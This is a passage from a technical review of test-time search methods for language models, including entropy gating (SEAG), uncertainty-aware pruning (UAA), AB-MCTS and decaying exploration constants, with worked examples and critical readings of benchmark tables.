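SEAG and the vote differ less in compute than in number of calls, because each call in the vote produces a whole solution, while most calls in a search produce much less. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, SEAG generated about 1,760 tokens per question and the vote about 940. SEAG also processed eight times as many prompt tokens. A vote over about 19 answers would have generated as many tokens as SEAG, but Lee and colleagues compared SEAG only with a vote over ten.

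They also changed parts of the method one at a time, using Llama-3-8B.

| Version | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| UCT, no gate | 82.8%, 84 calls | 81.5%, 95 calls |
| Ordinary PUCT, no gate | 84.0%, 85 calls | 81.8%, 98 calls |
| PUCT with group priors, no gate | 85.0%, 83 calls | 83.0%, 96 calls |
| The same, but stopping rule ignores group size | 84.5%, 96 calls | 82.8%, 111 calls |
| PUCT with group priors and gate (SEAG) | 86.0%, 42 calls | 84.8%, 46 calls |

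The gate saved by far the most calls, halving their number, and raised accuracy slightly. When questions were broken down by entropy, voting did well where the ten answers mostly agreed and tree search did better where they varied, which may explain the gain. The other changes affected between one and five questions each. Weighting by group size saved about 13% of the calls, but the two versions of the stopping rule used different thresholds, 11 and 8, which may account for some of the saving.

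The paper's list of default settings gives no value for τ. Judging by the call counts, it seems to have varied between models. On ARC, SEAG made about 36 calls per question beyond the initial ten with the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, but only 2.3 with the base version. A full search took about 100 calls, so the gate must have sent roughly a third of the questions to the search with the tuned model and about 2% with the base model. Yet the base model's answers probably varied more, since voting raised its accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the tuned model. A single threshold would probably have sent more of the base model's questions to the search, not fewer. If Lee and colleagues chose each threshold by its results on the test questions, some of SEAG's small lead over the vote comes from that choice.

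### Dispersion among candidate steps

Huang and colleagues' UAA (Uncertainty-Aware Allocation) applies a threshold inside the tree. It builds on the redundancy they found in a pilot study, where most continuations from the same point had a cosine similarity (a comparison of the directions of two embeddings) above 0.95. Continuations that were more alike reached fewer different final answers. Similarity among the candidate steps at a node also predicted similarity among the continuations that followed, so UAA can limit a subtree's budget before growing it.

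The measure of uncertainty is the dispersion of the candidates:

U = the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of candidates

Here eᵢ is the language model's internal vector for the last token of step i, so no separate embedding model is needed. Suppose three of four candidates are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and the fourth is a different idea with a similarity of 0.60 to each of them. Three pairs contribute 0.02 each and three contribute 0.40 each, so the average is U = 0.21. If all four were paraphrases this similar, U would be 0.02.

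When U is below a threshold λ, UAA keeps only the two candidates with the highest values and gives each two children instead of four, so the next level has 4 nodes instead of 16. At or above the threshold, the search keeps all four candidates and gives each four children. UAA does not change the value estimates or the selection rule.

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 by hand in all the main experiments. One value can serve several models and datasets because the program first rescales the dispersions of the states it is considering, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The threshold is therefore relative. Dispersions of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 become 0, 0.25 and 1, and so do dispersions of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.50. UAA would cut the budget at two of the three states in both cases, even though the candidates differ widely at every state in the second. The rescaling is straightforward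 in beam search, which compares many states at every step. It is less clear in MCTS, which expands one node at a time, because Huang and colleagues don't specify which other states the program uses for comparison.

### Why similar steps could need fewer samples

Huang and colleagues support the idea with a bound on how many steps the program must sample. After any given step, the model's final answer still has some entropy, h, because the model could continue in different ways. To estimate the average h at a node to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to sample n steps, where

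n ≥ (2·min(L²U, R²/4)/ε² + 2R/(3ε))·ln(2/δ)

R is the largest entropy the answer could have. The formula comes from Bernstein's inequality, a result about averages that requires fewer samples when the values vary less.

The link to dispersion assumes that h is Lipschitz, meaning that the difference in h between two steps is at most L times the distance between their embeddings. Candidates that lie close together then have similar values of h, so a few samples are enough. The rule that gives each kept candidate fewer children also assumes that low dispersion at a node carries over to the nodes below it.

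The bound supports taking more samples when dispersion is higher, but it doesn't support the specific numbers UAA uses. For a question with four possible answers, an ε of 0.2 and a δ of 0.05, the bound calls for 106 samples in the worst case and 18 when the dispersion is zero, while UAA uses four and two. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a guideline and set the numbers by experiment.

The bound also concerns the model's uncertainty about its own answer, which can be low when the answer is wrong. In the jacket question, "multiply $80 by 1.2" gives $96 and "multiply $80 by 1.25" gives the correct $100. The steps differ by one digit, and the model may have little uncertainty about how to finish after either of them, so h would be close to zero for both. Huang and colleagues point out that the same argument works with the probability of a correct answer in place of h if nearby steps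 have similar chances of success, which these two steps don't. Huang and colleagues also warn that the analysis doesn't limit the chance of discarding a correct branch.

### Large savings, little change in accuracy

Huang and colleagues added UAA to MCTS with a width of 4 and 100 simulations. They took each step's value either from the model's confidence, based on its token probabilities, or from a process reward model. The table gives accuracy and tokens per problem for Qwen3-32B. AIME24 has 30 problems.

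| Scorer | Benchmark | MCTS | MCTS with UAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | GSM8K | 98.0%, 48,500 | 99.0%, 7,000 |
| Confidence | MATH-500 | 88.0%, 134,500 | 89.0%, 14,100 |
| Confidence | AIME24 | 26.7%, 62,800 | 23.3%, 43,500 |
| Reward model | GSM8K | 98.0%, 16,900 | 99.0%, 9,500 |
| Reward model | MATH-500 | 84.0%, 27,800 | 84.0%, 18,100 |
| Reward model | AIME24 | 16.0%, 66,200 | 20.0%, 45,800 |

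The largest saving, 90% on MATH-500, depends on a baseline that used unusually many tokens. With confidence scores, plain MCTS used more than twice as many tokens on MATH-500 as on the harder AIME24 problems, and almost five times as many as it used on MATH-500 with the reward model. If the confidence runs with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and MATH-500 are excluded, UAA's savings range from 31% to 64%, including those for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop in accuracy on AIME24 from 26.7% to 23.3% amounts to one problem.

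Plain beam search with confidence scores was also a better starting point than MCTS. It solved more AIME24 problems (33.3%) with fewer tokens (33,600) than MCTS did with or without UAA.

It is less clear that the savings depend on choosing the right steps. On GSM8K, giving more steps the small budget by raising λ steadily reduced the number of tokens, while accuracy stayed almost flat. If accuracy hardly depends on which steps get the small budget, a search that uses it at every step might work about as well and would be the natural comparison.

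The tests outside mathematics used beam search, not MCTS. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require several unstated facts to answer. With UAA, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 64.3% to 72.0%, and its token use fell from 2,020 to 1,640. On Blocksworld, its accuracy rose from 62.2% to 67.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 37 problems, so the gain would be two problems. Llama-3.1-8B also gained about five percentage points on each benchmark.

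UAA gives the model no new information, so it can only change which of the model's own reasoning paths are kept. Huang and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote over the finished paths, and they note that pruning can change how many paths are counted. The higher score on StrategyQA may come from counting a different set of paths, so it doesn't show that the model relied on fewer false facts.

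### When the model is sure and wrong

Suppose the model answers $96 in 90% of its attempts at the jacket question. At least nine of ten samples will then be $96 in 74% of cases, and a gate that allows one dissenting answer will return $96 without a search. With fewer samples, less consistent errors are more likely to pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a separate method that uses no tree and stops when just two samples agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, two samples will agree on it in 64% of cases.

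UAA has an equivalent failure when most of the candidates at a node repeat the same mistake. If the correct step is close to them in the embedding space, U is low and the program keeps only the two candidates with the highest values. When those values are the model's own confidence, the program has no independent check to stop it from discarding the correct step.

Neither paper measures how often this happens. Lee and colleagues break down accuracy by entropy, which shows how often the vote is right when the answers agree, but they do not count the wrong answers that the gate accepts and a search would have corrected. Huang and colleagues state that their measure concerns uncertainty and not correctness, but they do not count the correct branches lost to pruning. In their pilot study, steps with more varied candidates tended to lead to higher accuracy, which is a further reason not to treat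 similarity as a sign of correctness.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures confident errors directly. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. As models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers, which is close to SEAG's measure, did not help detect self-consistent errors. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, entropy was higher for a varied error than for a correct answer 88% of the time, but higher for a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This follows almost directly from the definition, so the frequency of these errors is more informative.

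A gate much like SEAG's also fails to improve accuracy on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested the gate on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. If at least 75% of eight samples agreed, the gate returned their answer, and otherwise it took a vote over 64 samples. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate scored 36.8% and used 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64, which scored 36.9%. Where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

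Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the models' preference for certain letters, regardless of content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that accuracy on GPQA fell when the options were shuffled, because the models tended to avoid the letter D whatever it stood for. ARC is also multiple-choice, so a letter preference could lower the entropy there too. Shuffling the options between samples would help reveal it.

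All the models in the SEAG experiments predate the current generation, which usually reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of this reasoning by switching it on and off in the same Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. Errors also became less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A gate would therefore have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones would be harder to distinguish from confident answers because the wrong answers match more often.

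Searching on every question would not necessarily correct these errors. SEAG scored higher than the same search without the gate in all six comparisons, so the vote was probably right more often than the search on the questions that the gate answered directly. A search that uses the same model to propose and score its steps is likely to repeat the model's confident mistakes. More computation does sometimes help. *AERA* (2026) reports that on GPQA, adding samples turned a wrong answer into a right one 42 times and a right one into a wrong one 14 times, but those figures cover all the questions, not only the ones where the early samples agreed.

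A stricter threshold prevents only some errors, because no value of τ catches an error on which all ten samples agree. It also saves less computation. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a program that cuts off a single chain of reasoning once its provisional answer stops changing. Requiring more agreement there prevented mistaken stops only by giving up the saved computation.

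Setting the threshold well requires questions with known answers. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes this point about majority voting. When the model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples only strengthen it. Agreement alone can't reveal these cases, but labeled questions show how often they occur. On 6.6% of problems in the paper's experiments, the model produced the right answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote.

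Labels make it possible to measure the problem but don't remove it. Detecting an individual confident error takes information from outside the model, and Tan and colleagues found that a second model can supply some. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In every model they tested, a detector was better at finding such errors when it also used a second model's internal representation of the answer. Neither SEAG nor UAA uses a second language model in this way.

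## Choosing between a new attempt and a refinement: AB-MCTS

Nearly every search described so far sets the branching width in advance. UAA lowers it where the candidate steps agree, but never gives a node more than four children. Suppose the right first step is to divide $80 by 0.8, and the model proposes it in only one sample out of 20. If the search allows five children per node, there is a 77% chance that none of the five is the right step. In that case, further simulations can only show which wrong step scores best, and a larger exploration constant only spreads the visits among the same five. The search has converged prematurely during expansion, before the selection rule has made any choice. It may still recover if a later step corrects the mistake, but it can't sample a sixth first step at the root.

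Raising the cap to 50 children per node lowers the chance of missing the right step to 8%, but a search limited to 50 model calls would then use all of them on first steps.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem while developing its reasoning model R1. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. Text offers exponentially more possible continuations than chess offers moves, so the developers limited how far the search could extend each node. They write that this "can lead to the model getting stuck in local optima", meaning answers better than similar ones but not the best available. The report gives no figures for the effect. Another obstacle was that the search relied on a value model to guide every step, and the developers found it difficult to keep improving that model as AlphaGo's developers had done. They conclude that MCTS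 can help at inference with a value model trained beforehand, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remains a significant challenge.

### An extra option at every node

*Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) removes the cap with AB-MCTS (Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search), a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The root's children are fresh attempts at the problem. Each node below the root holds a complete answer, such as a program, and its children are rewrites of that answer based on feedback, such as error messages and failed tests. Since each answer can be scored directly, the search needs no rollouts.

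Standard MCTS expands a node once, adding a fixed number of children. In AB-MCTS, every node keeps an option called GEN, which adds another child however many the node already has. When the search selects GEN at the root, the model writes a new attempt, and when it selects GEN further down, the model rewrites the answer at that node. If the search selects an existing child instead, it moves down to that child and selects again in the same way. Each pass adds one answer to the tree.

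Older game-playing programs also widened their trees gradually, using progressive widening, which allows a node more children as it receives more visits. Inoue and colleagues argue that language models permit a better rule. All of a node's children are samples from the same model with the same prompt, so the scores of existing children are evidence about the next one.

UCT can't make this choice because it gives an unvisited option an infinite bonus, so the search would select GEN every time. AB-MCTS instead uses Thompson sampling, another solution to the bandit problem. The program predicts a probability distribution for the score of each option's next answer, draws one random score from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with a low average but a wide distribution sometimes wins, so the search explores uncertain options without an exploration constant.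 Because the draws are random, the program can also expand several nodes in parallel, which saves time when scoring is slow.

### Predicting the score of an answer that does not exist yet

The two main versions of AB-MCTS differ in how they predict scores. AB-MCTS-M uses a mixed model, a statistical model for data that fall into groups. Each existing child and everything below it form one group, and the score r of an answer in group j is

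r = α(j) + noise with standard deviation σ_y

α(j) = μ + a deviation with standard deviation σ_α

Here α(j) is the typical quality of group j, and μ is the average quality over all groups. A new answer would start its own group. The program has no scores for that group, but it can predict the group's quality from μ and σ_α, which it estimates from the other groups.

The following example uses invented scores. Three fresh programs for a coding problem have passed 0%, 10% and 20% of the tests. To keep the arithmetic short, σ_α is fixed at 0.2 and σ_y at 0.1, whereas the real method estimates both from the scores. Before seeing any scores, AB-MCTS-M expects μ to be about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting this expectation against the three scores gives

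μ ≈ (25 × 0.5 + 20 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2)) / (25 + 3 × 20) = 0.22

The weights are the inverses of the variances, 1/0.2² = 25 for the prior and 1/(0.2² + 0.1²) = 20 for each score. The predicted score of a fresh attempt is therefore 0.22. The predicted score of a rewrite is 0.8 times the existing program's score plus 0.2 times μ. The table shows each option's predicted score, the standard deviation of that prediction and the probability that Thompson sampling selects the option, first after these three programs and then after a fourth that scores 0.9.

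| Option | Prediction after three poor scores | Chance | Prediction after a score of 0.9 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt (GEN) | 0.22 ± 0.25 | 44% | 0.35 ± 0.24 | 6% |
| Refine the program at 0.0 | 0.04 ± 0.14 | 6% | 0.07 ± 0.14 | under 1% |
| Refine the program at 0.1 | 0.12 ± 0.14 | 16% | 0.15 ± 0.14 | under 1% |
| Refine the program at 0.2 | 0.20 ± 0.14 | 34% | 0.23 ± 0.14 | under 1% |
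| Refine the program at 0.9 | – | – | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 94% |

While all the programs are poor, the search is most likely to choose a new attempt, mainly because a new attempt's score is the hardest to predict. Once it finds one good program, it spends almost all its effort on refining that program. If the refinements score badly, the estimate for that program's group falls and new attempts become more likely again.

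The model does not use the order of the scores within a group. At the root, it therefore treats a series of rewrites whose scores rise from 0.2 to 0.8 the same as one whose scores fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

AB-MCTS-A, where A stands for node aggregation, needs less computation. It puts all the existing children of a node under a single option, CONT, and chooses between GEN and CONT before choosing a particular child. Each option has its own estimate and shares nothing with the others. One variant assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The other uses a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and is easy to update:

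Beta(0.5 + the sum of the scores, 0.5 + the sum of the shortfalls from 1)

At the root, scores from fresh attempts count toward GEN and scores from rewrites count toward CONT. After the three poor programs, GEN has the distribution Beta(0.8, 3.2), which averages 0.20. CONT has no scores yet and keeps its starting average of 0.50. AB-MCTS-A therefore favors refinement here, whereas AB-MCTS-M favors a fresh attempt. If three rewrites then score zero, CONT's average drops to 0.125 and AB-MCTS-A favors a fresh attempt instead. A fresh program that scores 0.9 raises the estimate for fresh attempts but not the one for refinement, which only the scores of actual rewrites can raise.

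Both versions still have settings, because someone has to choose the starting distributions. Inoue and colleagues used the same ones for every task and expect them to matter little once scores accumulate. But AB-MCTS makes separate estimates at each node, and most nodes in a tree of 128 answers have few scores, so the starting values affect choices throughout the search. The paper also describes all its starting distributions as centered on 0.5, but lists a starting mean of 0 for the normal variant.

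### Results with 128 calls per problem

Inoue and colleagues tested AB-MCTS with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, and allowed 128 model calls per problem. They compared it with repeated sampling, standard MCTS with five children per expansion, and sequential refinement, which repeatedly revises a single answer.

LiveCodeBench and CodeContest consist of competitive programming problems. The search scored each program on the public tests, and hidden tests determined whether the final choice was correct. ARC-AGI is a puzzle benchmark in which the model must infer from a few examples how one colored grid turns into another, then write a program that transforms a new grid in the same way. The search scored each program by the share of the examples it transformed correctly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three to five runs.

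| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | AB-MCTS-M | AB-MCTS-A (normal) | AB-MCTS-A (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| CodeContest, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
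| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 16.6 |

Sequential refinement came last on CodeContest and ARC-AGI with both models, and solved only 8.7% of the ARC-AGI problems with GPT-4o.

Inoue and colleagues conclude that AB-MCTS outperforms both repeated sampling and standard MCTS. Its average rank is better than either's, but the margins are small. AB-MCTS-M beat standard MCTS in five of the six comparisons, with an average lead of 1.9 points over all six. It beat repeated sampling in all four coding comparisons but lost by almost 3 points in both ARC-AGI comparisons, so its average lead was only 0.4 points. Its advantage is that it was never far behind, whereas each baseline did poorly in at least one comparison.

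The standard MCTS in these tests differed from AB-MCTS in both its selection rule and its width. Testing Thompson sampling with a cap of five, or UCT with a cap of 20, would show how much of the difference in performance comes from removing the cap. AB-MCTS built wider trees than standard MCTS, and standard MCTS did worst relative to repeated sampling on ARC-AGI, where many different attempts seem to help most. Both facts are consistent with the idea that a fixed width makes the search less effective.

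The ranking on ARC-AGI also depended on the number of model calls allowed. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V3, repeated sampling began to level off after about 200 calls, while AB-MCTS kept improving up to the limit of 512 and finished ahead.

Refinement mattered more in machine-learning engineering. Inoue and colleagues used three tasks from MLE-Bench, a set of past Kaggle data-science competitions. In each task, the model writes a program that trains a predictor. The search scored programs on a validation set, and the results below come from a separate test set. Lower scores are better in the first two competitions.

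| Method | Predicting material properties (error) | Identifying authors (error) | Predicting successful pizza requests (accuracy measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.065 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Sequential refinement | 0.059 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Standard MCTS | 0.076 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 0.060 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The best baseline differed across the three tasks, and AB-MCTS-M roughly matched or beat it on each. An adaptive width should help in this way when nobody knows beforehand whether new attempts or refinement will work better on a task. However, each figure comes from a single run with GPT-4o, because testing one program could take up to an hour on an expensive GPU.

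Comparing the methods by number of calls also doesn't clearly favor either one. A refinement prompt is longer because it contains an earlier answer and its feedback, and repeated sampling can make all its calls at the same time.

### Several models in one tree

Inoue and colleagues extended AB-MCTS-A to choose which language model writes the next answer. Each node has a separate GEN option for every model, and Thompson sampling chooses among them based on the scores of each model's answers so far. The search starts with a mix of models and shifts toward whichever does best on the problem.

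Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports tests of AB-MCTS on 120 problems from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, with 250 calls per problem and three reasoning models from 2025. Repeated sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the problems, and AB-MCTS with the same model found one for 27.5%, a difference of about five problems. The gap widened after about 50 calls. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the share to just over 30%. On one problem that none of the three models had solved alone, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program and the other two then corrected it.

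These percentages count a problem as solved if any of the 250 programs was right, but the benchmark allows only two answers. With a simple rule for choosing those two, which favored high scores and later answers, the multi-model search solved 19.2%. For more than a third of the problems where the search had found a correct program, neither chosen answer was right. Sakana AI names better selection of the final answer as a priority for future work.

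### Tests by other groups

In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) ran AB-MCTS-A on 182 LiveCodeBench problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used TreeQuest, the software that Sakana AI released with the method, and again allowed 128 calls. AB-MCTS-A solved 45.4% and standard MCTS 45.6%, a difference of less than one problem. On the hard problems, AB-MCTS-A scored 17.1% and standard MCTS 18.1%. Changing only the exploration constant of standard MCTS, between 1 and 2, moved its overall score by up to 1.3 points, more than the overall gap between the two methods.

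Fang and Wang's own method, ExTS, solved 46.2% of the problems overall and 19.1% of the hard ones. Like AB-MCTS, it compares a possible new child with the existing ones, and it estimates the new child's value by resampling scores already seen below the parent. But it branches only at nodes that score well enough compared with the rest of the tree. When Fang and Wang let the number of children grow regardless of a node's score, the overall result fell to 45.0%. The differences are small, but they suggest a search can waste calls by branching freely at low-scoring nodes.

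AB-MCTS did much worse in mathematics. Miyamoto and colleagues included AB-MCTS-M in their comparison, which let each method generate the same number of tokens and used a reward model to supply the scores. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of Math500 with 30,000 tokens per problem.

| Model | Repeated sampling | Plain MCTS | AB-MCTS-M, whole answers | AB-MCTS-M, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
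| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.6% | 79.1% | 76.6% | 71.1% |

The last column shows what can happen without a cap when each node holds one step of reasoning. With Llama and 10,000 tokens per problem, AB-MCTS-M produced on average fewer than one finished answer across all 60 problems from two years of AIME, while repeated sampling produced about 365. The search presumably kept opening new branches near the top of the tree and ran out of tokens before completing any. Inoue and colleagues designed the method for whole answers, where every node is already a candidate. The deficit was smaller or absent in that setting.

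Miyamoto and colleagues attribute the weak results to small budgets and to feedback that was only a single number, whereas a programming task would also supply error messages. Their reward model also scored nearly all answers close to 0 or 1, so the search couldn't use the scores to tell which of several half-right answers was worth refining.

On the university physics questions, where the scores came from the reference answers, AB-MCTS-M with whole answers did slightly better than repeated sampling. Averaged over three budgets, it reached 15.5% against 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 25.5% against 24.0% with Qwen3-32B, a difference of one or two questions.

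### When the score is wrong

Inoue and colleagues list the need for a reliable scorer as a limitation of AB-MCTS, and the invented example shows why. After a single score of 0.9, the search refines the program that earned it in 94% of its next choices at the root. This is efficient if the program deserves its score, but if a flawed program happens to pass the available tests, the search makes too few new attempts, as a search with too small an exploration constant would. The rewrites may then pass the same tests with the same flaw.

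Even in programming, the score only approximates correctness. Fang and Wang call LiveCodeBench's public tests a weak proxy for the hidden ones, and found that their method did better on this benchmark with a setting that reacts less strongly to differences in score. A similar problem may explain why the success rate on ARC-AGI-2 falls when 250 programs are narrowed to two final answers, since a program can reproduce every example and still transform the new grid incorrectly.

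Factual questions seldom come with even a partial test, because a statement such as "the treaty was signed in 1648" can't be run like code to see whether it fails. The score would have to come from another source, often a language model's own judgment, and a model can give a confident mistake a high score. None of the benchmarks in these experiments measured factual accuracy, so the gains of AB-MCTS on code and puzzles are not evidence that it reduces hallucination.

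## An exploration constant that shrinks with visits: results on science questions

In *Prompt-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Models*, Duan and Wang (2025) claim that their adaptive search reduces hallucination. Their method lowers the exploration constant c as visits to a node accumulate and uses the question's length to decide how to run rollouts. They tested it on science questions with GLM-4-flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

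### Two settings that change

Duan and Wang argue that a node with few visits needs a large c, so that the search tries different paths instead of settling early on a mediocre one. As visits accumulate, a smaller c directs the search toward the paths that have scored well. They don't give a formula for the decrease, a starting value for c or the number of simulations.

The second change affects the rollouts. The program rates a problem's complexity by its length and compares the rating with a preset threshold to choose between a greedy policy, like RAP's, and a random one. Duan and Wang do not state the threshold or which policy the longer questions get. The choice matters because greedy rollouts from the same node tend to repeat each other, so extra visits add little information. Random rollouts vary more, but they can make a good step look bad by following it with poor ones.

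Length is also a weak guide to difficulty. The jacket question has only 13 words but is easy to get wrong, while a question with a long preamble may need only a single fact. Because a question's length is known before the search begins, this rule chooses a setting for each question and does not respond to the search's results. However, Duan and Wang mention complexity "at the current node", so the program may also count the steps written so far. In that case, the rollout policy could change partway down the tree.

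### A rejected branch that never gets another visit

A shrinking constant can remove UCT's safeguard that a neglected branch eventually gets another visit. One natural schedule is c = c₀/√N, where N is the number of visits to the parent and c₀ is the starting value. Schmöcker and colleagues mention an earlier proposal of this kind by Tomáš Kozelek, who kept the constant within a fixed range. Without such a range, the bonus becomes

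c₀·√(ln N / (N·n(a)))

Since N grows faster than ln N, the bonus for a branch with a fixed number of visits n(a) shrinks toward zero. The table shows this bonus for a branch with two visits, along with AlphaZero's coefficient at the same number of parent visits.

| Visits to the parent | UCT bonus, c = 1 | UCT bonus, c = 1/√N | AlphaZero's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 1.251 |
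| 100 | 1.52 | 0.15 | 1.255 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 0.06 | 1.300 |
| 10,000 | 2.15 | 0.02 | 1.661 |
| 100,000 | 2.40 | 0.01 | 3.056 |

In the jacket example, the wrong step A had 8 visits and an average of 0.6, and the correct step B had 2 visits and an average of 0.5. With c₀ = 0.5, the constant c is 0.158 after these ten visits, and the search picks A. If the averages do not change, the search returns to B only when B's exploration bonus exceeds A's by 0.1. With c fixed at 0.158, UCT would return to B once the parent had 13 visits. If c keeps falling, the difference between the bonuses peaks at 0.092, when the parent has 17 visits, so the search never tries B again, whatever the budget. A larger c₀ would give B more visits, but the search could still abandon it permanently after a few more unlucky scores.

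A slower decrease would be safe in principle, because the bonus for a neglected branch keeps growing as long as c falls more slowly than 1/√(ln N). But that limit allows c to fall by only 42% between 10 and 1,000 visits, and a schedule that noticeably shifts the search toward exploitation is likely to exceed it. PUCT's bonus instead grows with √N, so dividing c by √N leaves a constant bonus of c₀·P(a)/(1 + n(a)). A branch that trails by more than this constant never gets another visit.

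Exploration also falls fastest at the root, because every simulation passes through it. After 50 simulations, c at the root is 14% of its starting value, while at a node with four visits it is still 50%. The search therefore becomes least likely to switch to a different first step, even though a mistake there affects everything below it.

All this assumes that N counts visits to the parent. Duan and Wang write only of visits "to a node", which could also mean the branch being scored. In that case, each branch has its own constant, a rarely visited branch keeps a large one, and UCT eventually returns to it. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about premature convergence.

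### AlphaZero's coefficient rises

AlphaZero's coefficient changes in the other direction. *Chess AI* (2021), a comparison of approaches to computer chess, gives the formula, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* gives the constants for MuZero's version:

c(N) = 1.25 + ln((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652)

The coefficient multiplies a PUCT bonus that already grows with √N, so a branch with a nonzero prior always gets another visit eventually. The coefficient itself rises only from 1.250 to 1.253 over the first 50 visits, so a short language-model search that copied this schedule would in effect have a fixed constant.

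AlphaZero's success is also weak evidence that a rising coefficient is better. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (ÚFAL, Charles University, 2021) notes that the AlphaZero paper offers no experiments to support the coefficient values it uses.

A guarantee of another visit may also have no practical value. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) analyzes AlphaZero's rule with a constant coefficient on a misleading tree like the one Coquelin and Munos constructed. With a depth of 20, equal priors and a coefficient of 4, the search needs at least 2^2048 simulations to find the full reward. If a search stops after 50 simulations, how soon it makes a second visit to a good branch matters more than whether it would eventually make one.

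### Schedules with a floor or a deadline

Other systems reduce exploration without letting it disappear. TESSERA, which Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026), in *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, developed to explain how drugs act on diseases, follows links in a database of biological facts. A language model supplies the priors and the scores, and the search uses PUCT with the coefficient

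c = c₀/(1 + αd) × (1 + β·e^(−N/K))

Here d is the depth of the node, N is its number of visits, and α, β and K are constants. The second factor falls from 1 + β towards 1 as N grows, so c never drops below c₀/(1 + αd), and PUCT's growing bonus still brings the search back to neglected branches. The first factor weakens exploration deeper in the tree. In TESSERA the lower bound on c is highest at the root, whereas a 1/√N schedule makes exploration weakest there once the search is under way.

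*DataMaster* (2026), which describes a system for automated AI research, divides the search into three phases. The exploration constant starts at its maximum, falls linearly during the second phase, and stays at a minimum above zero in the third. This minimum is meant to prevent premature convergence.

A constant can also fall to zero without doing much harm if it gets there only when the search ends. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, use

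λ = λ₀·(T − t)/T

where t is the number of evaluations so far and T is the total allowed, usually 1,000. After 100 evaluations, λ is still at 90% of its starting value. Under a 1/√N schedule, the constant at the root would be down to 10% after 100 visits, however much of the budget remained. BG-MCTS, by Miyamoto and colleagues, ties exploration to the remaining tokens in the same way.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their search without decreasing the exploration constant. In their system, MCTS-AHD, the language model writes heuristics, which are short programs that make quick decisions in optimization problems. One task was to find a short round trip through 50 cities, and another was to pack the most valuable items into a knapsack with limited capacity. The table shows how far the results fell short of the best possible, so lower is better.

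| Version | Round trip | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|
| λ falls from 0.1 to 0 | 10.661% | 0.059% |
| λ stays at 0.1 | 11.606% | 0.064% |
| λ falls from 0.05 to 0 | 11.080% | 0.056% |
| λ falls from 0.2 to 0 | 12.124% | 0.034% |

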